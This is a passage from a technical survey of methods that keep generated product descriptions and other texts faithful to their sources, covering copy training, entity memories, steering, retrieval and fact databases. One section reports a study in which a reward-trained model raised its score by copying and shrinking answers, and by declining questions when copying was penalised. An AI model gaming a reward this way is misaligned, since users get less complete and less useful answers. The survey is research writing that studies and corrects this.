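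Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained models to copy more from supporting passages. They began with six models' answers to 839 questions that came with such passages. Annotators had marked the words in each answer that the passage did not support. Models that copied more had fewer unsupported words. This is weak evidence that copying was the cause, since there were only six models and they differ in other ways too.

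They then wrote three kinds of prompt. The first allows only whole sentences from the passages, in a new order, and the second also permits short transitions. In the third, one model drafts an answer and a second reviews how much it copies, whether it is faithful and how well it reads, until the draft passes. Answers from the first prompt often had the highest faithfulness scores but read less smoothly, and those from the third usually balanced faithfulness and smoothness better.

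Answers from these prompts became training examples. The researchers used preference training, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, with high-copying answers as the preferred ones. Only 365 questions were needed. The main test was FaithEval, a benchmark with passages that contradict common knowledge, where the model has to answer from the passage:

| Model | Best earlier method | Copy-Paste training |
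|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 92.6% |

The method is probably less effective than these gains of 12 to 25 points suggest. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed them from the test, but the competing methods had not been trained on similar questions. With Llama-3-8B, the strongest competitor did better on another benchmark, which it had trained on, scoring 88.9% against 83.6% on the simplest questions. The results do show that a model can learn from very few examples to rely on its source over its memory. That would help with a product whose colour is unusual for its type, but choosing the right answer is easier than writing a description without adding unsupported facts.

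Rewarding a model for supported sentences can lead it to copy more and leave out needed information. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, was the share of sentences that an automatic checker found supported by the source passages. Training raised this score from 87.1% to 98.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, but the share of its words copied in runs of five or more also rose, from 38.8% to 72.8%. Its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of expected short answers that it included fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

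The reason is simple arithmetic. If s_a is the share of the model's own sentences that are supported, s_c the share of copied sentences that are supported, and ρ the proportion of sentences that are copied, then:

reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

In one set of human-labelled answers, 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of those they copied. At those rates, a model's reward would rise from 87.8% if it copied nothing to 93.0% if it copied half its sentences and 98.1% if it copied them all, without the model getting any better at writing its own.

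A penalty for copying did not solve the problem. It cut the copied share to 11.8%, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, and many of its remaining sentences merely restated the question. Pham and colleagues instead gave credit sentence by sentence. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of it consists of copied runs of at least five words.
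2. The checker does not already consider it supported by the question alone.
3. The checker finds it supported by the passages.

Training then compares each sentence with all the other sentences written for the same question, so a copied sentence gets no benefit from being in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the median number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators found that one model's share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. The trained models were also less likely to decline to answer, including when the passages didn't contain the answer, which is a drawback for a shop that would rather omit a detail than guess it.

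The experiments used questions and passages, not product data, but the five-word threshold would suit product text well. A description could repeat "silk" or "high-waist straight jeans" from its source without losing credit, while a whole sentence copied from the supplier's page would get no credit. A sentence about an unlisted zip would also get no credit, provided the checker detected that the zip wasn't in the source.

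## Experiments with entity labels and a keyword memory

A pointer-generator learns when to copy, but it has no separate step for choosing the type of the next word. It may therefore copy a colour where a brand belongs, or take the wrong brand from its vocabulary. In 2019, Chan and colleagues tried to prevent this with the Fidelity-oriented Product Description Generator (FPDG), which first chooses a type of word, such as "brand" or "colour", and then looks up a keyword of that type.

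### Choosing the type before the word

Entity labels suit product data because the keywords are mostly entity words, which name things like a brand, colour or style. In Chan and colleagues' data, 89.72% of the input keywords are entity words, or about nine of the ten in an average source. The model uses 36 labels. For the jeans, "ZARA" would have the label "brand" and "blue" the label "colour". The model writes a description as follows:

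1. The encoder turns the keywords into vectors. It uses self-attention, which lets each keyword's vector take in information from the others.
2. The keyword memory stores each keyword with its label. The label is the key, which the decoder searches, and the keyword is the value, which the search returns.
3. The decoder takes in the last word of the text so far, together with that word's label. An ordinary recurrent decoder uses one LSTM for this step. FPDG combines three in a single cell, so the decoder follows the sequence of labels as well as the sequence of words.
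4. The decoder compares its current state with the labels in the memory and puts nearly all its attention on one of them.
5. The keyword stored under that label helps to determine the next word.

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, the fashion brand Tory Burch appears in the data as "toryburch". Where the name belongs in the text, the model's attention focuses on the label "brand". The memory returns the keyword with that label, "toryburch", and the model writes it.

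Searching by label should help most with rare names. "toryburch" may appear only a handful of times in the training data, too few for the network to learn where copywriters use it. The label "brand" appears far more often, so the network can learn where brands in general belong, and the memory can supply the right one.

The near-exclusive choice in step 4 comes from a function called the Gumbel softmax. If sᵢ is the score of label i, its weight is:

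weight of label i = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here gᵢ is random noise, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose "brand", "colour" and "style" have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Without noise and with τ at 1, their weights are 63%, 23% and 14%, so the memory would return a blend of "ZARA", "blue" and "straight". With τ at 0.2, "brand" gets more than 99% of the weight, and the memory returns almost pure "ZARA". The noise makes the network sometimes try other labels. Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, training can adjust the scores, which it could not do directly if the network picked the label with the highest score.

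Chan and colleagues also added a second task to the training. At each step the network has to predict the label of the next word, and errors in this prediction increase the loss:

total loss = word loss + 0.6 × label loss

When the next word in the reference is "blue", training also penalises the network for giving the label "colour" too little probability. This penalty does not favour "blue" over "black", because both are colours. It teaches the network when to mention a colour, but the right colour has to come from the memory.

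### The human ratings

Chan and colleagues trained FPDG on about 404,000 pairs of keywords and descriptions from Taobao. Three people rated 100 texts for fidelity on a scale from 1 to 3. FPDG averaged 2.38, significantly higher than the 1.91 for a pointer-generator (p < 0.01). The kappa scores for agreement between the raters were only 0.35 and 0.49, so they often disagreed about individual texts.

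The paper's abstract describes this result as a 25% increase in fidelity. This means that the average rating was 25% higher (2.38 compared with 1.91), not that FPDG made 25% fewer errors. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the same ratings ran from 0 to 2 instead of 1 to 3, the averages would be 0.91 and 1.38, and the increase would be 52%.

The averages give only a rough idea of how many descriptions contained an error. If the raters gave only whole numbers, an average of 2.38 means that between 31% and 62% of FPDG's ratings were below the top score. For the pointer-generator, the range is 55% to 100%. FPDG was probably more faithful, but a shop could not tell from these figures whether one description in three or three in five would need correcting. It is also unclear whether FPDG improved on the 48% error rate from Chan and colleagues' preliminary study of an older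 system, since 48% lies within FPDG's possible range.

Counting facts would have been more informative than a single rating from 1 to 3, which cannot distinguish omitted facts from added ones. In *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020), raters assessed 100 texts per model by the table of facts a reader could reconstruct from each one. Precision is the share of those facts that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's facts that the text includes. By these measures, the bad description of the jeans has a precision of 33% and a recall of 40%, because it makes six statements and only "straight" and "jeans" are in the source. The good one scores 80% on both, because it leaves out the brand and adds the claim about hiding fat.

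### Which part of the model helped

FPDG differs from the pointer-generator in its decoder cell, memory and training loss, and human raters compared only the complete systems. Chan and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time, but scored the reduced versions only with BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which measure similarity to a reference text. A wrong attribute barely changes these scores, so the contribution of each part to fidelity is unknown.

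Some of the competing systems also received label vectors as part of their inputs. Their BLEU scores barely changed, so the labels alone do not explain FPDG's better overlap scores. The raters did not assess these versions, so the labels alone may have made the competing systems more faithful.

FPDG predicted the next label correctly 64.12% of the time, far better than the 3% expected from choosing randomly among 36 labels. At that rate, a text of 63 words would still contain about 23 wrong predictions. Many of these would be harmless. If the reference mentions the colour before the cut and the model mentions it after, the prediction counts as wrong even though the description is just as faithful. But the memory is useful only if the model predicts the right type of word, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish harmless reorderings from incorrect lookups.

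The design also allows several kinds of error. For example, a label does not distinguish between two keywords of the same type. If a source lists blue jeans with white stitching, "blue" and "white" both have the label "colour", and the model needs other information to determine which one describes the fabric.

Missing attributes are harder still to handle. If copywriters often mention a material that isn't among the keywords, the label loss trains the network to predict a material at that point. The memory then has no material to return, but the decoder can still write one from general word patterns. FPDG can write features that its source lacks, such as the zip in the Prada description. The copy-only rule of Yuan and colleagues is stricter about the words on its list, because the decoder has practically no chance of generating them without copying. FPDG's memory makes the right word more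 likely but doesn't rule out the others.

The model, like the copy-only rule, should therefore be better at preventing contradictions of a stated attribute than at preventing plausible additions or unsupported claims made of ordinary words. The fidelity rating combines all these errors, so it cannot confirm this.

### Conditioning on the reader, aspect or style

Other product writers also condition on attributes, but for a different purpose. Their labels are instructions about what to emphasise, whom to address or how to sound, and they may have nothing to do with whether the text is true. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Knowledge-Based Personalized Product Description Generation in E-commerce*, built such a system, KOBE, for Taobao. Its source is the product's title, and it has three further inputs:

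- The aspect is appearance, texture or function.
- The reader category is one of 24 groups, such as "housewife" or "geek".
- The outside knowledge consists of five randomly chosen entries about words in the title, from a Chinese knowledge base.

KOBE learns a vector for each aspect and each reader category. It averages one of each and adds the result to the vector of every word in the title. The training labels were assigned automatically. A program assigned the aspect labels based on the adjectives in each reference, counting "soft" towards texture and "elegant" towards appearance.

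The steering made the texts match the instructions more often. An automatic check recovered the intended aspect from 74.6% of the texts, compared with 63.0% for a transformer that received only the title. For the reader category, the figures were 86.0% and 71.9%. But these checks used the same methods that had labelled the training data, and they measure whether the text matches the instruction, not whether its claims about the product are true.

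Steering can conflict with faithfulness. When Chen and colleagues changed only the target reader and kept the product title the same, KOBE described a children's desk made of superior wood for a housewife and a computer desk made of rubberwood, with a multifunctional design for storage, for a geek. Sellers' titles often list several uses, so the source may support both descriptions. If it doesn't, changing the reader led KOBE to add unsupported facts about the product.

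The outside knowledge carries a similar risk. For a resin lamp, KOBE retrieved the statement that resin is transparent. That describes the material in general, but this lamp's resin might be painted or opaque. Removing the knowledge raised BLEU from 7.6 to 8.2 and made the wording about a quarter less varied. Chen and colleagues suggest that barely relevant knowledge lowers BLEU, but they did not measure whether it introduced false claims.

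The decoder in *Automatic Generation of Pattern-controlled Product Description in E-commerce* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) can vary the product category, length and style of a description, according to *Information Discovery in E-commerce* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025). The system is also a pointer-generator, and any protection against invented attributes would have to come from its copying, because a description can be unfaithful at any length or in any style.

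Style alone can introduce unsupported statements. In *Stylized Data-to-Text Generation*, Jing, Song and colleagues (2023) aim to write formal text for a shop page and informal text for a live-streamed sales show from the same attributes. In one example, the informal text for a facial cleanser with a built-in foaming device adds that the speaker has used the cleanser and was surprised by how well it worked. Neither claim is in the attribute list, but personal recommendations are part of the style of such shows.

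Jing and colleagues' system takes the style from a sample text, which also contains facts about a product, so it tries to mask the sample's content and keep only its style. If the masking fails, that product's attributes could end up in the description of another.

### When the requested aspect is missing

*Automatic Controllable Product Copywriting for E-Commerce* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at the retailer JD that uses a prefix to control which aspect of a product a description covers. The system puts the name of the aspect, such as "battery" or "heat dissipation", before the product information, and a language model continues with the description. The information includes the product's title, brand, attributes and any text that software can read in its advertising images. An automatic classifier rated 95.71% of the descriptions as matching the requested aspect,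 but the same classifier had labelled the training data.

Filippova's control codes steer the generator toward text that sticks to the source, whereas an aspect code sets the topic. The generator can therefore receive a request for "heat dissipation" even if a laptop's specification doesn't mention cooling. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the system responded to that request by describing thin fan blades and a double heat pipe. Those details are plausible for any laptop, so a reader would have to check the specification to detect an invention. A shop could avoid the problem by requesting only aspects that its data cover.

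Guo and colleagues acknowledge that early descriptions contained attributes inconsistent with the product, so they added a correction step after generation. Handwritten patterns find the values of common attributes in the text, and a program replaces any that differ from JD's database. For example, it would change "black" to "blue" if the database lists a pair of jeans as blue. It cannot correct attributes that the patterns don't cover or invented features for which the database has no value.

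### Trading variety for accuracy

In *Controllable and Diverse Text Generation in E-commerce*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe Apex, a system they built for Taobao that controls the order of the keywords. A seller might want "affordable" before "charming" for one shopper and after it for another. Apex followed the requested order in about 97% of cases, compared with 40% for a plain encoder-decoder.

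Apex also adjusts how much its texts vary. Its decoder receives a random vector along with the keywords, so the same keywords can produce different descriptions. During training, a KL divergence measures how far the distribution of this vector, given the reference, moves from a baseline distribution. A higher divergence allows more varied texts but makes them less accurate. Apex keeps the divergence near a chosen target by changing the weight of its penalty in the loss:

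weight = −0.01 × e − 0.0001 × (sum of e over all steps so far)

Here e is the target minus the current divergence, and the weight must stay between 0 and 1. If the target is 2 and the divergence is 7, e is −5, so the first term adds 0.05 to the weight, which pushes the divergence down. When the divergence is below the target, the weight falls and the divergence can rise again.

Twenty-five graders saw the keywords and the reference and rated the relevance of 200 texts per method from 0 to 2. Apex scored 1.72 with a target of 2 and 1.67 with a target of 5, which fits the expected trade-off, though the difference is small. Because the graders saw the reference, they may have given credit for guesses that happened to match it.

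One source for a skirt has the keywords "contrasting colour", "tassel", "charming" and "hemline". The plain encoder-decoder added a check pattern, and another system added velvet fabric. Apex avoided both errors but put the tassels on the hemline. Both keywords are in the source, but nothing there links them, so the placement is a guess, as with copied words in the wrong role.

### Faithfulness results from the steering studies

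Faithfulness was seldom the main measure in this work. The abstract of *DeepDepict* (2021), another personalised product writer, reports improvements in variety, BLEU and personalisation. Two studies that steer text about customer reviews did ask people about faithfulness. *Comparing Apples to Apples* (2023) generates sentences that compare products on a chosen aspect, and *Generating Attractive and Authentic Copywriting from Customer Reviews* (2024) writes advertising text about one aspect of a review. These are the human measures closest to faithfulness in the studies that report one:

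| Study | Human measure | Comparison system | Steered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Consistency with world knowledge, 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.80 |
| Shao and colleagues | Relevance, 0 to 2 | 1.57 | 1.72 |
| Guo and colleagues | Valid and informative enough to display | 95.66% | 96.29% |
| *Comparing Apples to Apples* | Fidelity | 77.5% | 86.5% |
| *Generating Attractive and Authentic Copywriting from Customer Reviews* | More faithful to the review | 34.33% | 55.33% |

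KOBE's raters judged whether a description was reasonable given what people know about the world. "Black jeans" passes that test even if the jeans in the source are blue, so the score measures plausibility and would reward the guesses that are hardest to detect. A later study, *Probing Product Description Generation via Posterior Distillation* (2021), asked people about correctness. Its model scored 2.91 on clothes and shoes, while competing models, including KOBE, scored about 2.5.

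JD's reviewers could reject a text for dull writing as well as for a false claim, so the 0.63-point advantage over the stronger of two competing systems gives little information about invented attributes. The other competitor was also close, at 93.88%.

*Comparing Apples to Apples* offers a more relevant result. Its baseline steers a language model by repeatedly altering the model's internal state during generation, to favour certain words or satisfy a classifier. The better system uses the aspect to guide generation in a single pass. Crowdworkers rated its sentences higher for fidelity and also for relevance (92% against 79%), but fewer of them made a comparison (69.5% against 73.5%). Controlling the aspect is therefore compatible with better fidelity, although part of the gain may come from making fewer comparisons.

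In the study of customer reviews, evaluators compared pairs of texts for 100 reviews and judged the remaining 10.33% equally faithful. The preference is encouraging because the comparison system was a model fine-tuned on the same kind of task. But the more faithful text in a pair may still contain invented facts, and a text faithful to a review repeats any mistakes the customer made.

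## Experiments with entity memories, entity plans and retrieved facts

The keyword memory in Chan and colleagues' generator holds only what one source states, so its contents change with every product. Other systems use a memory of facts about the world, which stays the same for every input and may cover a million people, places and companies. Such a memory can supply true statements that the source doesn't support, while a memory of the input can only help the generator use what the source already contains.

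Basketball reports are a good test of input memories, because a program can check many of their statements against the score table.

### Extracting statements from basketball reports

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, paired about 4,900 basketball reports with tables of team and player statistics. A table has 628 records on average, each with a type, an entity and a value, such as "points, Russell Westbrook, 50". To score a generated report, a program extracts records from its text and looks them up:

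1. It finds the names and numbers in each sentence and forms every possible pair, such as "Miami Heat" and "95".
2. A classifier predicts what each pair expresses, such as points or rebounds, or that the two are unrelated.
3. The program checks whether the table contains the resulting record.

Precision is the share of extracted records that appear in the table. The classifier was more than 90% accurate on new text, but it found only about 60% of the records it could have. Human-written reports scored 92%, so a score slightly below 100% may reflect extraction errors as well as false statements.

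Wiseman and colleagues compared copy models with a simple template program. The program writes a sentence about the game's result, one about each of the six highest scorers, and a closing sentence. Its precision was 99.3%, while the best copy model reached 71.8%. But the copy model had the higher BLEU score, 14.5 compared with 6.8 for the template.

The design of the copy mechanism made a large difference. The best model first chooses whether to copy, much as a pointer-generator does, and if it copies, it chooses only among the values in the table. Another version chooses among table values and ordinary words together. Its precision on the development games (those set aside for tuning) was 47.0%, compared with 71.1% for the best model. The better model also had labels marking the copied words in the references, so the gain may not come from the design alone.

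In a report on a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets, the best copy model gave both teams the same number of wins and losses. It also wrote that the Rockets got more rebounds than the Rockets. Both errors confuse roles, as did the description of the battery case as a games console.

The same report places the win "in front of their home crowd", which no record supports. The automatic check misses this claim because it contains no number. For the same reason, it misses that the template's closing sentence always gives the Dallas Mavericks and the Bulls as the next opponents. A generator can therefore score 99.3% and still invent something in almost every report. On a product page, such a check would work for a battery life or a width, but not for a claim that jeans will not slip.

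### One vector per player

Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2019), in *Data-to-text Generation with Entity Modeling*, gave a copy model a memory with one vector for each player and team. Each vector starts as an average of the vectors for that entity's records, passed through a learned transformation. The network can then update it after every word:

new vector = (1 − δ) × old vector + δ × candidate vector

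The candidate comes from the decoder's current state. The values in δ lie between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the old vector and 1 replaces it with the candidate. Another gate can block the updates for all entities at once. The updates are meant to follow the report's focus as it moves from one player to another.

The decoder also applies attention in two stages, first to the entities and then to the records of each entity:

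weight of a record = weight of its entity × weight of the record within that entity

Suppose the decoder gives Dwight Howard an attention weight of 0.9 and, within his records, gives his points a weight of 0.8. His points then get a total weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while James Harden's points can get at most the remaining 0.1. Grouping a product table's records by size in the same way could stop a model from taking the width of the wrong size.

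These are the results on the basketball test games. The last column is an estimate from the other two:

| Generator | Precision | Correct statements per report | Incorrect statements per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy model of Wiseman and colleagues | 74.80% | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Earlier system that plans the content first | 87.47% | 34.3 | 4.9 |
| Entity memory | 92.69% | 30.1 | 2.4 |
| Template | 99.94% | 54.2 | 0.03 |

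The copy model scores slightly higher here than in the original study because Puduppully and colleagues used an updated extractor. They also built the memory up in steps and measured precision on development games, including a set of baseball games:

| Version | Basketball | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Copy model | 79.40% | 92.65% |
| With two-stage attention and fixed entity vectors | 93.02% | 93.71% |
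| With vectors updated after every word | 90.85% | 89.19% |
| With the gate that can block updates | 91.97% | 88.16% |

Grouping the records by entity produced the whole gain in precision. Updating the vectors lowered precision in both sports but helped the model cover more of the facts in the human-written reports. A shop that cares mainly about avoiding errors would do better with the fixed vectors.

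The gain from grouping is unlikely to come from a larger network. Based on the published layer sizes, the fixed vectors and their attention add about 360,000 parameters, while the output layer alone has about 6.8 million. The training data are the same.

On baseball, the full model was less precise than the plain copy model, which tended to write about one or two players and get most of their facts right. The entity memory produced more facts but sometimes attached them to the wrong player. The baseball extractor was also weaker, with 83.4% precision, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

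Human raters counted contradictions in sentences from 30 reports per sport. On basketball, the average was 0.80 for the entity memory and 0.90 for the planning system, not a significant difference. The raters did not judge the plain copy model on basketball, so they did not check the largest gain found by automatic metrics. On baseball, the average was 0.52 for the entity memory and 0.40 for the copy model, which was also not a significant difference.

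### Writing a list of entities first

A generator can also list the entities it will mention before it writes the text. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder-decoder transformer to summarise articles this way. They put a list of the names, dates and numbers in each reference summary in front of that summary. The model learned to produce the list from the article, and then the summary from both.

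A program can delete from the list every entity, or part of one, that the article doesn't contain, and the model then writes the summary from the shortened list. In one case the model planned "Walsall", "Falkirk", "Liam Leahy" and "two", and wrote that the football club Walsall had signed the defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. After the program removed "Liam" and "two", the new summary called him just Leahy but added that he came on a free transfer.

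After the same kind of deletion, a second model, trained on cleaner references, wrote that Walsall had signed him for an undisclosed fee. The two claims conflict, so at least one is wrong. The program checks neither phrase because neither counts as an entity.

Narayan and colleagues tested the method on XSum. They split the test articles by whether the article contained every entity in its reference. Three people rated the faithfulness of each summary from 1 to 5, for 50 articles in each group. "Filtered" models trained on only the 62,700 pairs, out of 204,000, whose references named no entity missing from the article:

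| Version | Article contains all reference entities | Some reference entities missing |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 4.20 | 3.15 |
| List | 4.13 | 3.31 |
| List with deletions | 4.09 | 3.53 |
| No list, filtered | 4.39 | 3.37 |
| List, filtered | 4.19 | 3.55 |
| List with deletions, filtered | 4.41 | 3.85 |

None of the differences in the middle column is significant. In the last column, the model with both filtering and deletion was rated significantly better than the model with neither (3.85 against 3.15). But with the training data held constant, the gain from deletion alone was not significant. On CNN/Daily Mail, where references repeat more of the article, the rating was 4.63 with or without deletion.

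An automatic count shows the effect of deletion more clearly. In the harder group, the article contained 36% of the entities in the unfiltered model's summaries before deletion and 75% afterwards. The same network wrote both summaries and only the list changed, so the comparison isolates that effect well. A quarter of the entities were still unsupported because the list guides the decoder but does not restrict it to the listed entities. Planning without deletion did not help, because a model trained on references with invented names also plans invented names.

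ROUGE-1 fell from 49.0 to 44.9 in the harder group after deletion, as one would expect with divergent references.

For the jeans, the list might be "ZARA, blue, high-waist, zip", and the program would delete "zip" before the model wrote a sentence. This is one of the few methods so far that could stop a guessable addition; the copy-only rule and the keyword memory largely miss these. It would need a tagger that labels "zip" as a product feature, since one for names, dates and numbers would miss it. The program also checks only whether a word occurs in the source, so it would not catch a source word used in the wrong role.

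### A memory of Wikipedia entities

*A Unified Encoder-Decoder Framework with Entity Memory* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents EDMem, a model that stores one vector for each of the million entities that Wikipedia pages link to most often. The model learns these vectors together with the rest of its parameters from 39 million Wikipedia passages.

At each marker that opens an entity name, the network compares its current state with the stored vectors. As in ordinary attention, it then adds a weighted average of the vectors to its state, but here the average covers only the 100 best matches. The network is also trained to give the correct entity a high weight, with Wikipedia's links as the main source of correct answers.

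In the free version, the decoder can still write any name after the marker, while a restricted version limits it to the names of the entities with the highest weights. One task was to explain why it is false that the Chicago Symphony Orchestra started in Indiana. The free version wrote that the orchestra started in Utah, although Utah was not among its five best matches. The restricted version wrote "Illinois".

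On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the free version answered 42.2% correctly and the restricted one 43.8%. A network with the same language-model training but no memory reached 27.5%. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the model with parts of the memory hidden. Hiding more entities lowered its accuracy on questions whose answer is an entity, but barely changed its accuracy on other questions. With the whole memory hidden, it did no better than the network without one.

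The stored vectors clearly matter, but the experiment does not show whether this is because they hold knowledge or because they make the model larger. The memory adds a million trained vectors that the comparison network lacks, and hiding entities removes both parameters and knowledge. The model with the memory is also trained on an additional task, linking names to entities.

Human ratings of longer texts also improved but are harder to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 3, the correctness of answers to search questions rose from 1.57 for BART to 2.49 for the restricted version. For explanations of true and false claims, it rose from 1.63 to 2.04. The raters judged 50 examples of each against a reference. They did not rate the network without a memory, so part of the gain could come from EDMem's extra training on Wikipedia.

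### Retrieving passages for each reply

Retrieval keeps the knowledge as text outside the network. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) applied retrieval to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. One network turns the conversation into a vector, and a search finds the Wikipedia passages, usually five, with the most similar vectors. BART then writes a reply from the conversation and the passages.

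The systems differ in how they combine the passages. RAG-Token mixes them at every word:

p(next word) = Σ p(passage | conversation) × p(next word | conversation, passage, words so far)

The sum is over the retrieved passages. RAG-Sequence instead scores a whole reply under one passage at a time, then combines the scores. Fusion-in-Decoder encodes each passage separately but lets the decoder attend to all of them together.

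Annotators judged 100 replies on topics absent from the training conversations. They counted a reply as a hallucination if some of it was factually incorrect or mixed up different ideas:

| System | Passages | Hallucination | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | none | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
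| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

In one conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART wrote that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, it gave the correct birth year, 1977.

The reduction is far too large to be due to chance, and it does not come from new training text, since BART's pretraining data already included Wikipedia. Supplying the passage during generation evidently helped much more than including it in the pretraining data. Retrieval adds a second network, but that network only finds passages. The annotators were researchers from the same laboratory and saw the retrieved passage beside each reply, so they knew which systems used retrieval. This may have exaggerated the difference somewhat.

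Hallucinations increased when the models were given more passages. With Fusion-in-Decoder, the rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%, which is unlikely to be chance even with only 100 replies. If a shop retrieved pages for several similar pairs of jeans, a generator could take the colour from one page and the fastening from another. The description would then match none of the products, even though every detail came from a retrieved page.

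### Facts in an external database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, moved individual facts out of the network and into a database. Their method works as follows:

1. Language models mark the facts in a Wikipedia corpus of about three billion tokens. Each fact has an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon's date of birth. This yields a database of 54.6 million facts.
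2. In the training text, a lookup request and its answer stand before the words that state the fact.
3. The training loss leaves out the answers, so the network learns to ask for a value and use it, but gets no reward for memorising it.
4. When the network writes a lookup in use, a program finds the most similar entry in the database and inserts its value into the text.

The researchers trained small models with and without lookups and had them write short biographies. FactScore, the measure they used, splits a text into separate facts and reports the percentage that a trusted source supports:

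| Network | Without lookups | With lookups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124 million parameters | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Llama 2 design, 176 million | 10.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-2 design, 355 million | 14.4 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 design, 382 million | 14.0 | 31.9 |

This comparison separates the effect of the memory from the effects of model size and data better than EDMem's does. The networks in each pair have the same design and learn from the same Wikipedia text, which also supplies the facts in the database. The remaining difference is that larger models marked those facts. With the database switched off, the largest model's score fell from 31.9 to 12.8, slightly below the 14.0 of its counterpart trained without lookups. The gain therefore depends on the database, not on better training of the network.

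About two thirds of the facts were unsupported even with lookups. The models are very small by current standards, and the database holds only simple facts about entities. Retrieving whole articles worked slightly worse for biographies with the 355-million-parameter network (20.1 against 23.9), but much better for completing short factual statements (75.8% correct against 58.7%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that full passages contain more of the facts needed to complete those statements.

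Other recent designs put the memory back inside the network. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), a layer searches several million trained keys and uses only the values of the best-matching ones. *MLP Memory* (2025) trains a separate network to imitate a retriever and mixes its predictions with those of the language model. Both store what the training corpus contained, so neither can replace a product specification.

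Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) controlled for size most strictly in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Their memory, Engram, uses the last few tokens to look up stored vectors, and a gate shrinks the result towards zero when it doesn't fit the context. They compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing Engram with one that used the same number of parameters and amount of computation. Engram raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.4 points.

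The score for finding several stated items in a long text, which matters more for product descriptions, rose from 84.2 to 97.0. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the lookups handling routine word patterns, which leaves more attention for the rest of the text. A memory of facts about the world may therefore also help a model read its source. However, the scores measure correct answers, and a model that finds "blue" in a long specification could still add a zip that the specification doesn't mention.

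### When the product is missing from the memory

Shops often need descriptions of products that are too new to appear in any training corpus. A memory of the input handles these products best because the system builds it from the source when it generates the text. The entity list also needs no earlier record of the product, since the program compares the list only with the source. An unfamiliar brand name can still cause problems if the network has no well-trained vector for it.

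EDMem is the least suited to products outside its million entities, because it has no vectors for them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised fields may need additional training. The restriction on names, which changed Utah to Illinois, could then introduce errors. If a brand is missing from the memory, the decoder cannot write its name after the marker and can only choose another brand that is in the memory.

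With retrieval or an external database, the shop can add the new product without retraining the network. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on 200 invented authors. When they removed entries from the database, the model lost the chosen facts but kept the others. *KARLA* (2026) addresses a case closer to the shop's, where the user already has a database and wants the language model to answer from it. It generates its training examples from that database.

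A missing entry can still cause errors, because a similarity search may return a different entry instead. The retriever in the conversation study returns a fixed number of passages, however poorly they match. Wikipedia covered the test topics, though they were new to the model, so the low hallucination rates don't show what happens when the right passage doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues accept a database entry if its similarity to the request is at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. A request for the colour of ZARA's new high-waist jeans might well retrieve the colour of last year's low-waist pair.

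The studies of world memories also measure whether statements are true or match a reference, not whether a given source supports them. Their measures could therefore count a general fact as correct even if it is wrong for the product on sale. KOBE's outside knowledge carries the same risk. A shop can avoid both problems by retrieving only the entry for the exact product number from its own catalogue, which then becomes part of the source.

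## Measurements inside the model, and decoding rules that favour the source

Putting the exact catalogue entry in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will use it. If the model correctly describes a pair of jeans as blue, it may have taken the colour from the entry, or it may have written "blue" because most jeans are blue. A model that writes "blue" by default will describe red jeans incorrectly.

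One way to tell whether the source influenced a word is to run the model with and without the source and compare the word's probabilities. For example, if adding the source raises "silk" from 0.10 to 0.45 but leaves "blue" at 0.60, the source affected only "silk". Another way is to find the parts of the network that carry words from the source to the output, then disable or strengthen them and see whether the output changes.

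### Attention heads that copy

Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, which run side by side and each have their own weights over the earlier text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. A head counted as copying a token if the model wrote a token from the hidden sentence while the head gave its highest attention to that same token. The retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that a head copies in this way:

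retrieval score = tokens the head copies / tokens in the hidden sentence

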